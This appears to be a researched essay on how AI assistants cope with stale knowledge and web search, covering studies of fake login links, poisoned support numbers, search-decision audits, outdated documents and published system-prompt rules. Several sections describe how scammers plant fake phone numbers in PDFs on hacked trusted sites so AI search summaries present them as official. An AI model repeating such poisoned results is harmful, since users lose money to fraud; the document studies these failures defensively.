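Russell & Bromley had no website, and assistants seem to have trouble saying that something doesn't exist. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes someone who got a support number for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery delivery service, from Google's AI summary. The person who answered asked the caller to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart has no phone line, only chat. Few honest pages mention a helpline or regional shop that doesn't exist, so a fake page has little competition in the search results.

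### Wrong login pages

Assistants make different kinds of mistakes about login pages depending on whether they can search the web. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, from July 2025, describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models without web access. Netcraft, a security company that sells the detection and removal of fraudulent sites, asked the models where to log in to 50 brands, using prompts such as "I lost my bookmark." The models named 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

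Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so its data don't support its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up at a site the brand didn't own. If a model gave a bank's real address 99 times and an invented one once, half of the domains would be wrong, but only 1 per cent of the answers would be.

A year later, Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) repeated the exercise with four assistants that search the web: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They gave 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. Netcraft found a malicious link in 1.7 per cent of the answers, or about 50. One assistant recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the American department store Kohl's. In another answer, Copilot's first link led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo.

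The 34 and 1.7 per cent figures measure different things, so the fall doesn't mean that search made assistants twenty times safer. The first is the share of domains that the brand didn't own, and the second is the share of answers that gave a site controlled by attackers. A malicious search result leads to a page that is ready to collect the user's password, while an invented address usually leads nowhere, at least until someone registers it.

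### Fake support numbers

Phone numbers are harder to check than web addresses, because a fake one doesn't contain a misspelt brand name. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested seven AI models with 178 questions about brands. The models gave a number for 91 per cent of the questions, and 36 per cent of those numbers did not match the brand's customer service page. Some of these may be old numbers or belong to another department, but 59 per cent of the sources the models cited were third-party sites, where scammers may be able to post fake numbers.

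Scammers also plant fake customer service numbers on sites that people have good reason to trust. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes how they break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDF files containing these numbers. The sites' administrators don't notice the files, but Google's software finds them, and Google's AI answers then present the numbers as official.

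Marcia Hannon, one of the victims Couch-Friedman interviewed, needed to change flights for a group of six elderly travellers. She first tried the number for Swiss International Air Lines on their tickets, but it was dead, and the airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her. After more than an hour, she searched Google, rang the number it displayed and reached a supposed agent at once. The agent sent an authorisation form with the airline's logo. American Express flagged the $4,500 charge that followed as suspicious before it went through. Assistants often recommend ringing a number from an old document, which is good advice, but they also need to tell people what to do when nobody answers.

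By September 2026, researchers in Israel had detected attacks of this kind on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that thousands of new posts appeared every day, and that archived copies kept supplying the false numbers after website owners deleted the originals. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for the programme that pays people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary between queries.

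AI models' answers vary, but that is a poor reason to dismiss a report of fraud. When the marketing agency Fractl asked AI models the same question twice, about half of the recommended brands changed, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). If a fake number appears in 2 per cent of answers, a tester who asks 20 times has about a two-thirds chance (0.98^20) of never seeing it. But 2,000 of every 100,000 people who ask would still see it.

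### When the search returns the fraudster's page

An assistant won't know about last week's scam unless it searches, and the search may lead it to cite the scam's own website. A search can also return legitimate pages that are out of date, but a fraudulent page is a worse problem because its author can write it to match the question and put today's date on it.

Sources can agree on a falsehood because they share an origin, as they did about the SQLite flaws. Google's AI summary gave fake US reservation numbers for the airline Emirates and cited ten sources, some of which looked like government and university sites. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that attackers had hacked or manipulated all ten. If each page had a one in ten chance of showing a fake number, ten independent pages would all be wrong once in ten billion times, but ten pages planted by one gang would all be wrong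 one time in ten. In December 2025, the security firm Aurascape described a similar campaign against airline customers, in which it found false numbers on hacked government and university sites and popular blogs.

Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78 per cent of traditional attempts to manipulate search rankings. But pages written specifically for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

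A model can check search results against its memory, even if that memory is old. A large bank seldom changes its web address, and the address appears often in training text. If the top search result for Wells Fargo is a page on a free hosting service, as it was when Netcraft tested Perplexity in 2025, the mismatch with the remembered address should count heavily against the result. The check is weakest for smaller institutions and brands, where people need it most. Netcraft found that models got the addresses of regional banks and credit unions wrong more often, probably because these appear less in training data, and Podqi found that risky links were more common for small brands. The check also fails after a takeover such as Russell & Bromley's, when the remembered address is out of date.

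### A text about an unpaid toll

Suppose that in December 2026 a driver receives a text about an unpaid road toll of $6.99. It threatens a $50 penalty at midnight and links to a page that accepts card payments. The driver asks an assistant with a June 2026 training cutoff whether the debt is real.

An assistant that answered badly from memory would say that toll operators do send reminders by text, that $6.99 is a normal amount, and that the driver can pay through the link or call a helpline number the assistant supplies. Some operator may once have sent such reminders, but the assistant may have invented the helpline number. The low amount doesn't show that the text is genuine, because the fraudster probably wants the card details more than the $6.99.

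A good answer from memory could be: "This is probably a scam. Scams often combine a small fee, a penalty within hours and a link asking for card details. I don't know whether anyone has reported this exact message, because my information ends in June 2026. Don't use the link or reply. If you have driven on a toll road recently, check your account in the operator's app or on the website printed on an earlier bill. If you have already entered your card details, ring the number on the back of the card now."

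This advice still works if the assistant is wrong that the message is a scam. A driver who does owe the toll will find it in the account and can pay it there, which takes a few minutes. The assistant gives no web address or phone number from memory, and instead refers the driver to an app, a bill and a bank card that the scammer didn't supply.

An assistant with search can find information missing from its training, provided it doesn't start from the link or number in the text. It should find the toll operator's site through the state transport department's website, then compare the site's address with the one in the text, character by character. Next it should look for a warning from the operator or the police. If the operator posted one on 2 December describing the same midnight penalty, the assistant can say that the text is a scam, cite the warning with its date, and tell the driver where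 to report it.

If the search finds no warning, the assistant should say so, add that the scam may be too new for one, and keep its original advice. If it finds a page describing the link in the text message as the official place to pay, the assistant should treat that page as possibly part of the fraud unless the operator's own site has the same link. If the driver replies that the phone number on the old bill no longer works, the assistant should suggest the app, the operator's office or a letter, and should not pass on a number from a PDF on a university's website.

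## An audit of when five commercial assistants search the web

A search tool helps with last week's scam only if the assistant uses it. The Maduro denials don't show how often assistants search when they should. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured this for five commercial models in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*. They gave each model 400 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for a search.

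### The questions and the two scores

Each of the 200 news questions asks for one fact from an article dated 17 or 18 November 2025, which is after the training cutoff of every model tested, as far as the researchers know. One question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in India's capital on 18 November (gold). The other 200 questions have widely known answers that don't change, such as the name of the treaty that regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question also offers the choice "Not enough information to answer", so a model can always abstain. The researchers gave each model every question twice, once with its maker's search tool available and once without.

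The researchers summarised the results in two scores that run from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions:

NAS = (aware − unaware) / number of news questions

With search available, a response is aware if the model searched and then answered correctly. It is unaware if the model did not search and then abstained, answered wrongly, or answered correctly for a reason that did not match the reference explanation. Other responses count as zero, including a wrong answer after a search. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the common-knowledge questions:

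KIS = (confident and correct − wasteful) / number of common-knowledge questions

A response is confident and correct if the model gave the right answer and a matching reason without searching. It is wasteful if the model searched or abstained. A separate language model judged whether the reasons matched.

For example, GPT-5 mini searched and answered correctly on 77 per cent of the news questions. Without searching, it abstained on 2 per cent and answered wrongly on 1 per cent, which gives a score of 0.77 − 0.03 = 0.74. The judge rejected its reasons for a few correct answers, which lowers the score to 0.72.

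The table shows how four of the models did with search available. It leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash because the researchers' code recorded a search every time that model replied, whether or not it had searched.

| Model | Searched on common knowledge | Searched on news | News: right after a search | News: abstained without a search | News: wrong without a search | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
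| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 77% | 2% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 78% | 4% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 64% | 19% | 29% | 0% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 20% | 47% | 10% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on about nine in ten news questions and on 2 of the 200 others. Their KIS would be 0.98 and 0.97 if it left out the judge's opinion of their reasons, so they made almost no unnecessary searches.

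Mistral Small rarely searched, but when it did, it got 38 of 39 questions right. On the 152 news questions it did not search, it abstained on 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. Having the search tool raised its accuracy on the news questions only from 39 to 42 per cent. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that the model may detect that it lacks the information without searching for it, or may simply tend to abstain. A general tendency to abstain seems unlikely, because with search switched off no model abstained on more than 0.5 per cent of the common-knowledge questions.

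The awareness score deducts as much for abstaining without a search as for answering wrongly without one, and deducts nothing for a wrong answer after a search. But someone asking about a new fraud would be better off with "not enough information" than with false reassurance, whether or not the assistant had searched first. For questions about threats, the separate columns in the table are therefore more useful than the score.

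### Questions that sound timeless

Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained a temporal cue such as "2025", "November", "recent" or "latest", compared with only one of the common-knowledge questions. A model could therefore have done well by searching whenever a question contained such a cue, so the researchers split the results into questions with and without one.

| Model | Searched, with a cue | Searched, no cue | NAS, with a cue | NAS, no cue |
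|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

GPT-5 mini failed to search on 17 news questions, about 15 of which had no cue. But it must have responded to more than cues, because it searched on 82 per cent of the news questions without a cue and on 1 per cent of the common-knowledge questions, all but one of which also had no cue. An unfamiliar name or an oddly exact figure probably signalled that the answer was not in its training data.

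The missed searches also did little damage in this test. GPT-5 mini got 11 of those 17 questions right, abstained on 4 and got 2 wrong. The four answer options helped, since a model can often rule some of them out, but a user asking about a threat does not supply options.

The question "Is this app safe?" contains no date or unusual detail. If the app is a well-known PDF reader whose update system criminals took over last week, every word of the question is still familiar, and the model has probably learned from many pages that the app is fine. Assistants may therefore search less often for such questions than the 77 to 82 per cent found in the audit, where even the uncued questions asked about particular news items. Nobody has yet measured how often assistants search when asked about threats.

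*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) had already found the same dependence on time in GPT-4o. Whether the answer to a question changes over time predicted the model's searches more than twice as well as any measure of the model's uncertainty that the paper tested. That is a sensible basis for searching if the assistant can tell which answers change. But the study's own classifier, built to make that distinction, wrongly treated the answers to some questions with superlatives as permanent. One was "What is the most popular social network in the world?", which has the same form as a question about the safest password manager.

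Even rewording a question can change whether a model searches. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had people rewrite 600 questions twice each without changing the meaning. For one 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen family, rewriting changed whether it looked something up in up to 55 per cent of cases. Spelling mistakes made models more likely to skip a search they needed. They also cut one system's accuracy from 63 to 51 per cent on questions that required several facts. Someone who has just clicked on a bad link is likely to type in a hurry, and the resulting mistakes may make an assistant less likely to search when a search is most needed.

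The audit's instructions may have strengthened the effect of cues. When search was available, the researchers told the models to use it only for "current, real-time information" or obscure facts they did not know. Following this instruction would mean looking for signs that a question was about something current. But GPT-5 mini, which never received the instruction because of a coding error, still had a search rate 16 points lower when the cue was missing.

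### How far the results carry

That error also makes the comparison between models unfair, because the differences between products may partly reflect what the researchers sent them. GPT-5 mini received none of the shared instructions, while the others were instructed to search sparingly. Grok 4 Fast also received an irrelevant sentence about extracting invoice data.

The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are hard to interpret. It appeared to search on 124 news questions but abstained on 79 of them. For 31 of those, its recorded reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which recalls Gemini 3's treatment of 2025 as fiction. But the test setup may be the cause here. The researchers limited the model's output to 100 tokens (word fragments) and used a second request to extract the final answer, and the search results may never have reached that second request.

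Some of the questions are faulty too. One asks when Monster Beverage's share price reached its highest point in the past year, and the correct option is the latest of the four dates. Others refer to "the article" without naming it, so no search could answer them. A question about a television series relies on a premiere date of "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday. With search switched off, the models correctly answered 69 to 79 per cent of the news questions they attempted, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so the audit can't show whether the same question would trigger a search on a second try.

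Mistral Small's low search rate and the gap between cued and uncued questions are effects too large for these flaws to explain. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones behave differently. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14 per cent of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58 per cent, Grok-4.3 on 77 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83 per cent. Many everyday prompts need no search, so a low figure isn't necessarily a fault. But a person who switches assistants may go from one that rarely searches to one that usually does.

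Amani and colleagues also tested how much of the difference in search rates comes from the developer's instructions. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the published search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, another OpenAI model. o4-mini then searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's own 140. Instructions can change the search rate, but most of the difference came from the models. In real ChatGPT conversations donated by users, searches became more common over time on every topic, but health questions triggered them less often than travel questions did. An error about a medicine can do much more harm than one about a hotel, so this is another sign that assistants don't search according to the stakes.

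### When searching makes answers worse

Searching the web for every question would solve the problem of cues but create others. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search after it has stopped improving the result. Its test has 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some of these ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some contain a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out necessary context (what the capital of Georgia is).

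Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. On the unanswerable ones, it lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. To include the expense, Xie and colleagues calculate tokens per correctness:

TPC = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

Tokens per correctness (TPC) measures how many tokens a model uses for each correct response. It counts the tokens the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads, and 500 for each search. Abstaining counts as correct if the question has no answer. With search, the average TPC doubled from 382 to 765. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy peaked at about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at abstaining.

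This is partly because people mostly write online about what they know. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models correctly abstained about 90 per cent of the time or more when every document contained such a sign, but less than 20 per cent of the time when none did. Similarly, a search about a scam that started this morning returns pages about older scams and the company being impersonated, and none of them will mention that nobody has reported the new scam yet.

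Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50 to 60 per cent on average in six models, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Questions with missing context remained the hardest. Models recognised only 28 per cent of them without search and 22 per cent with it. "Is this app safe?" is one such question if the user hasn't named the app. The assistant has to ask which app they mean, because no search can reveal it.

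Searching can also make answers to ordinary questions worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an assistant should consider before it uses a tool. Need is whether the model would do badly without the tool. Utility is how much the tool would change the quality of the answer. Affordability is whether that gain is worth the cost. They measured utility by having the model answer each question with and without the tool and taking the difference between the scores.

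In one test, models had to describe 500 people, places and other things taken from real chats. Without search, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave poor or middling descriptions of 350 of these, and search improved 154 of them. The model's descriptions of the other 150 were good, and search made 48 of those worse.

The choice of questions mattered more than the number of searches. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself and searched on 32 per cent of the questions. Choosing the better of the answers with and without search for each question would have scored 0.94, with searches on only 39 per cent of them. That score is somewhat inflated, because choosing the better answer afterwards also benefits from random variation between the two attempts. Even so, GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as this ideal policy and gained almost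 nothing, so many of its searches must have been on questions where searching didn't help.

### Outdated pages and unopened ones

A search can return a page that was right when written but is wrong now. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform rules in which official guidance had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly from memory, then showed it one outdated document. A Llama model abandoned 30 per cent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 per cent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent.

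Better knowledge did not protect a model from outdated information. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly from memory, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Software answers were more resistant: four open models lost 17 to 35 per cent of their correct answers, even when instructed to follow the document. That is somewhat reassuring for users asking which version of a program to install, but even the lowest rate, about one in six, is high for security advice.

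Putting a date on the document helped surprisingly little. Ahmed and colleagues kept the document and question the same and changed only the supposed current date, so that the advice was either still valid or out of date. The models mostly gave the same answer either way. When the prompt included the date the advice stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the current answer in 47 to 50 of 50 cases. A software maker could therefore make an old advisory that recommends version 4.2 safer for assistants to read by adding a line saying that version 4.5 replaced it on 10 June.

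The opposite failure occurs when the model's memory is out of date and the search has found the new fact. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. In August they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed that Chriss was chief executive, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

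In 54 per cent of the cases in which it searched, Luna opened no page and answered from the short extracts that search engines show under each link. In a controlled version of the test with seven model set-ups, 6.4 per cent of answers based only on extracts were stale, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model opened a page and cited it. When the researchers put the right page into the prompt, Google's gemma-4-31b accepted none of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, down from 14. This suggests that failing to read the page was the main problem, although harder questions might also have led models both to skip reading and to make mistakes.

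Telling an assistant always to trust search results would have prevented some of the errors that Walters and colleagues found, but it would have caused more of the errors seen in the study of outdated documents. Telling it to trust its memory would have the opposite effect. The assistant has to work out whether its memory or the search result is newer, and it can rarely do that from a two-line extract.

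### When a search is worth its cost

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model should use a tool only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. For a question with a right and a wrong answer, this becomes a simple rule. Let m be the probability that the answer from memory is wrong, q the probability that the answer after a search is wrong, L the loss to the user from a wrong answer, and c the cost of the search, including the user's wait. Answering from memory has an expected cost of mL. Searching has an expected cost of qL + c. Searching is cheaper when mL is greater than qL + c, so the assistant should search when

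(m − q)L > c

The table applies this to two questions. The numbers are illustrative, though some are based on evidence. The models in the audit answered about 99 per cent of the common-knowledge questions correctly without search, so m is 0.01 for the trivia question. The trivia column generously assumes that a search never fails. For the security question, m comes from the earlier example of a program that receives three security updates a year, where a six-month-old answer has a 78 per cent chance of being out of date. In the test with GPT-5.5, search fees were about 0.6 cents per question searched, and the table raises the cost to 2 cents to allow for the wait.

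| | Which treaty regulates the arms trade? | Which version of this program is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that memory is wrong (m) | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Chance that a searched answer is wrong (q) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | $0.10 | $500 |
| Cost of a search (c) | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Expected gain, (m − q)L | $0.001 | $340 |
| Search? | No | Yes |

For the trivia question, a search would be worthwhile only if it made an error at least 20 percentage points less likely than answering from memory. For the security question, one fewer error in 25,000 answers is enough. When the stakes are high, the decision to search therefore depends almost entirely on whether searching makes an error less likely.

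Published estimates of q vary a lot. With live search, GPT-5.6 Luna was wrong on about 6.5 per cent of plain questions about changed facts, excluding abstentions. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports error rates of 29 to 39 per cent for four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 288 questions about events after their cutoffs, in tests updated in August 2026. Those models could search only twice per question, and most failures came from badly worded searches or poor choices of source. When a separate program ran a Google search for them, the same models were wrong on only 9 to 15 per cent of questions. A developer can therefore reduce q considerably without changing the model. Even at 39 per cent, searching on the security question would gain about $195.

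If q is larger than m, higher stakes make searching worse. A model may remember a large bank's web address correctly 99 times in 100. If fraudulent pages make searched answers wrong 2 per cent of the time, relying on the search adds an expected loss of $5 when an error costs $500. A fraudster's login page also tends to cost the user more than an invented address does, so a fuller version of the rule uses a separate loss for each kind of error:

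m × (loss from a memory error) − q × (loss from a search error) > c

In the example, the assistant could also abstain and tell the user to open the program's own update menu, which takes a dollar's worth of time and always works. The searched answer still has an expected cost of about $50, because it is wrong one time in ten, so the referral is cheaper than either answer. Mistral Small's abstentions would therefore be less harmful than its score indicates, if it also told users where to look. An assistant can search and refer the user to the menu in the same reply.

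The hardest number to estimate is m. A model that treats the question about the PDF reader as settled might set m at 0.01 and q at 0.05, and under the rule it would not search. If the true value of m is 0.2, that decision forgoes an expected gain of $75 at the same stakes. The model's own confidence is a poor basis for estimating m because it comes from old pages that describe the app as fine. Kale found that confidence is no better for estimating q, since models became overconfident once they could search.

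A developer can set m according to the kind of fact, rather than the model's confidence or the user's wording. Whether an app is safe can change in a day, so the assistant should treat every such question as though it contained the word "today". If the user has not named the app, the assistant should ask which one they mean. It should then search for recent security reports on that app, read the maker's notice itself rather than just the extract, and check whether a later notice has replaced it. If it finds nothing, it can say so and give the date of the newest page it read.

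## Written instructions from Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers can write rules for handling outdated knowledge into a model's standing instructions, or system prompt. Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps and is the only major AI lab to do so, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Google doesn't publish the system prompt for its Gemini app, so outsiders can't compare its rules with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

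### The cutoff passage in Claude's prompt

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German version of a documentation page, gives the English text of the prompt dated 1 September. About 200 words near the end of the prompt cover the model's knowledge cutoff. The table lists the main rules and the failure that each seems meant to prevent.

| Rule for Claude | Likely target |
|---|---|
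| Answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone on today's date | Assuming that no time has passed since the cutoff |
| On current matters, such as who holds an office, give the last known answer, warn that it may be outdated and point to web search | Stale answers without a warning, and unhelpful refusals |
| Neither confirm nor deny later claims that only a search could verify | False denials like those about Maduro, and agreement with hoaxes |
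| When giving a web address, identifier, figure or name that it can't verify, say so | Invented links, phone numbers and CVE details |
| Admit to not knowing if there is no real basis for an answer | Guesses |
| Mention the cutoff only when relevant | The same warning on every answer |

Anthropic doesn't explain these rules, so the right-hand column is an inference. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) also reads system prompts as lists of things a model did before its developer told it not to.

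The first rule gives the model the starting assumption that Gemini 3 lacked. A well-informed person from June 2026 who learned that it was now December would expect to have missed five months of news. Anthropic's software replaces a placeholder in the prompt with the current date, but stating the date does not reliably change how a model uses the rest of its knowledge.

The second rule works well for officeholders. If leaders stay in office for five years on average, the chance that one has left within five months is about 8 per cent, so the last known name is usually right. The rule works much less well for threats. Most official warnings last for days, so one in force in June has nearly always ended by December, and the model's training data doesn't cover any that have replaced it. A model that follows the rule anyway may answer that it has no information about any warning, which a user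 could easily take as good news.

Some of the instructions are also in tension. Anthropic wants Claude to warn users whenever its knowledge could be out of date, which applies to most questions about the present. But it also wants Claude to keep caveats brief and to mention the cutoff only when relevant. Claude therefore has to judge which facts have probably changed, an ability that instructions can't give it.

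Anthropic added the rules about unverifiable details and guessing in Fable 5.1; they were not in the prompt for the previous model, Fable 5. They are also missing from the prompt for another current model in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), revised on 9 November, which otherwise has the same cutoff rules with a date of May 2026. A much earlier prompt for Claude 3 Opus, quoted in PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025), asked the model to remind users that it might hallucinate, but only when the information was very obscure. A new fraud often uses a familiar company's name, so a model may not treat it as obscure. The Fable 5.1 rule is broader, but it still lets Claude give a phone number it can't verify if it adds a warning, and a worried user may ring the number anyway.

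Fable 5.1's prompt also leaves no gap between the end of the model's reliable knowledge and the end of its training data. Anthropic gives June 2026 for both, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. A fraud first reported that month therefore falls within the supposedly reliable period, even if early coverage of it was thin. In 2025, Anthropic told Claude 4 that its reliable knowledge ended in January, although its training data ran to March. Willison guessed that this might stop the model from answering confidently about two months for which it had only incomplete reports.

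### Facts written in by hand

The Claude 4 prompt of May 2025 told the model not to agree with or deny claims about events after its cutoff. It also stated that Donald Trump had defeated Kamala Harris in November 2024 and taken office on 20 January 2025. The general rule did not cover these facts, because both events happened before the model's cutoff at the end of January.

Anthropic needed the correction because models had learned from older text to reject Trump's years of false claims that he won the 2020 election. Willison explains that without the line in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would have denied that Trump was president. Anthropic removed the line in April 2026 for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

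A model could also dismiss a real threat because it resembles an old hoax. For example, a model that has learned from hundreds of pages that a rumour about a phone virus is false may well disbelieve the first report of a genuine case.

The Opus 5 notice about the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 is more carefully written than the election facts were. Willison says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. It states that the events came after the model's training and that the notice is the model's only source of information about them. It instructs Claude not to deny the suspension, and to check for newer information if it can search. Claude can therefore confirm the event without treating the notice as final.

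Another handwritten passage in the same prompt has become outdated. It describes the redirection of some questions from Fable models to Opus 5 as "very recent". The phrase was in the prompt on 24 July and still there on 9 November.

### From offering to search to searching

The published prompts contain few rules about when to search. Willison learned from Fable 5.1 that the search guidelines are in separate blocks of text, added depending on which features are on, and Anthropic doesn't publish these. A model's account of its own instructions is imperfect evidence, but leaked copies of Claude's prompts do contain search rules.

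According to a copy of Anthropic's instructions that leaked in May 2025, which Willison quotes, Claude was to answer from memory on stable subjects and search immediately on time-sensitive ones. If it was unclear whether a search was needed, Claude was to answer directly and offer to search. "Is this app safe?" would probably have been an unclear case, so Claude would have answered from its training data before searching.

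In April 2026, Anthropic moved closer to telling Claude to search before answering. Willison quotes a new section of the Opus 4.7 prompt that told Claude to use search or another tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it, and to check for a suitable tool before saying it lacked access to something. These instructions applied only when the model detected that information was missing, so they did not cover cases where it already had an outdated answer. The section does not appear in the published prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so Anthropic may have dropped it or moved it to the unpublished blocks.

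Anthropic has also stopped specifying how many searches to run. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts, using a leaked copy. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it asks for as many as a good answer needs and no more. Breunig suggests that Claude may have followed the old numbers too literally. That would have been risky for security questions. For example, the safe version number of a program is a single fact, but one search may find an advisory and miss the later notice that replaced it.

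### The correction about the NEDA helpline

The prompts for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all direct Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the one run by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). NEDA closed its helpline in 2023, about three years before Fable 5.1's cutoff. The model's training data probably included reports of the closure, but also many older pages that recommend the helpline, so a later cutoff may not be enough to correct the answer.

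The 28-word sentence is a quick patch that Anthropic can apply for every user of its apps without retraining the model. It also includes the reason for the change, so Claude can explain it to someone who has found the old number. Some evidence suggests that prompt changes of this kind work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse at responding to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with the problem.

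The correction is in Anthropic's published prompts, which apply only in its own apps. Willison confirmed this limit by asking Claude a question through the developer interface. A chatbot that a clinic builds on Claude lacks the correction unless the clinic's developers write one.

Anthropic also cannot correct every outdated fact this way. The NEDA sentence does not help a British fraud victim whom the model refers to Action Fraud instead of its replacement, Report Fraud. By mid-November, a model with a June cutoff had missed 40,000 or more software vulnerabilities. Corrections for these at 28 words each would run to over a million words, which the model would have to process before every conversation.

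The sentence could also cause new errors. It names the recommended organisation but gives no phone number, so Claude still has to remember the number or search for it. It has no date, so if the recommended helpline closes, the prompt will cause outdated answers. It also describes NEDA, rather than NEDA's helpline, as "permanently disconnected", so a model that took this literally could tell a user that NEDA no longer exists.

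A newer rule in the Opus 5 prompt avoids most of these problems because it contains a procedure instead of a fact. Between July and the end of October 2026, Anthropic added instructions on over-the-counter medicines for children. If search is available, Claude looks up the product's label and checks it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it gives no dose from memory and refers the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. The rule stays correct when a manufacturer changes a dose. However, it covers one narrow subject, and applies only if the user has said the medicine is for a child.

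### Uncertainty in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That value covers outdated knowledge, but it is far more general than Anthropic's rules for what a model should do past its training cutoff.

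The Model Spec applies more widely than Anthropic's prompt. It covers OpenAI's models both in ChatGPT and in products that other companies build on them, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains, so it applies to a shop's chatbot too. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so their behaviour shouldn't depend on what each business writes in its own prompt. But the Spec is a target, and OpenAI concedes that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" it. Anthropic has a comparable document, the Claude Constitution, which emphasises character more than rules, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

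A principle's force depends on its level in the Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists avoiding factual errors as a user-level principle in the February 2025 edition, and expressing uncertainty as only a guideline, which is weaker. Users can explicitly override a user-level principle, while context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision kept this arrangement. If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, a business that asks for short, confident answers could unintentionally suppress warnings about outdated information.

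Businesses' instructions can also have gaps. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) imagines a developer who tells a model to use its browsing tool for questions about recent news. That instruction would cover questions about an earthquake but might not cover a letter about an electricity meter, because the user may not know that the letter is in the news.

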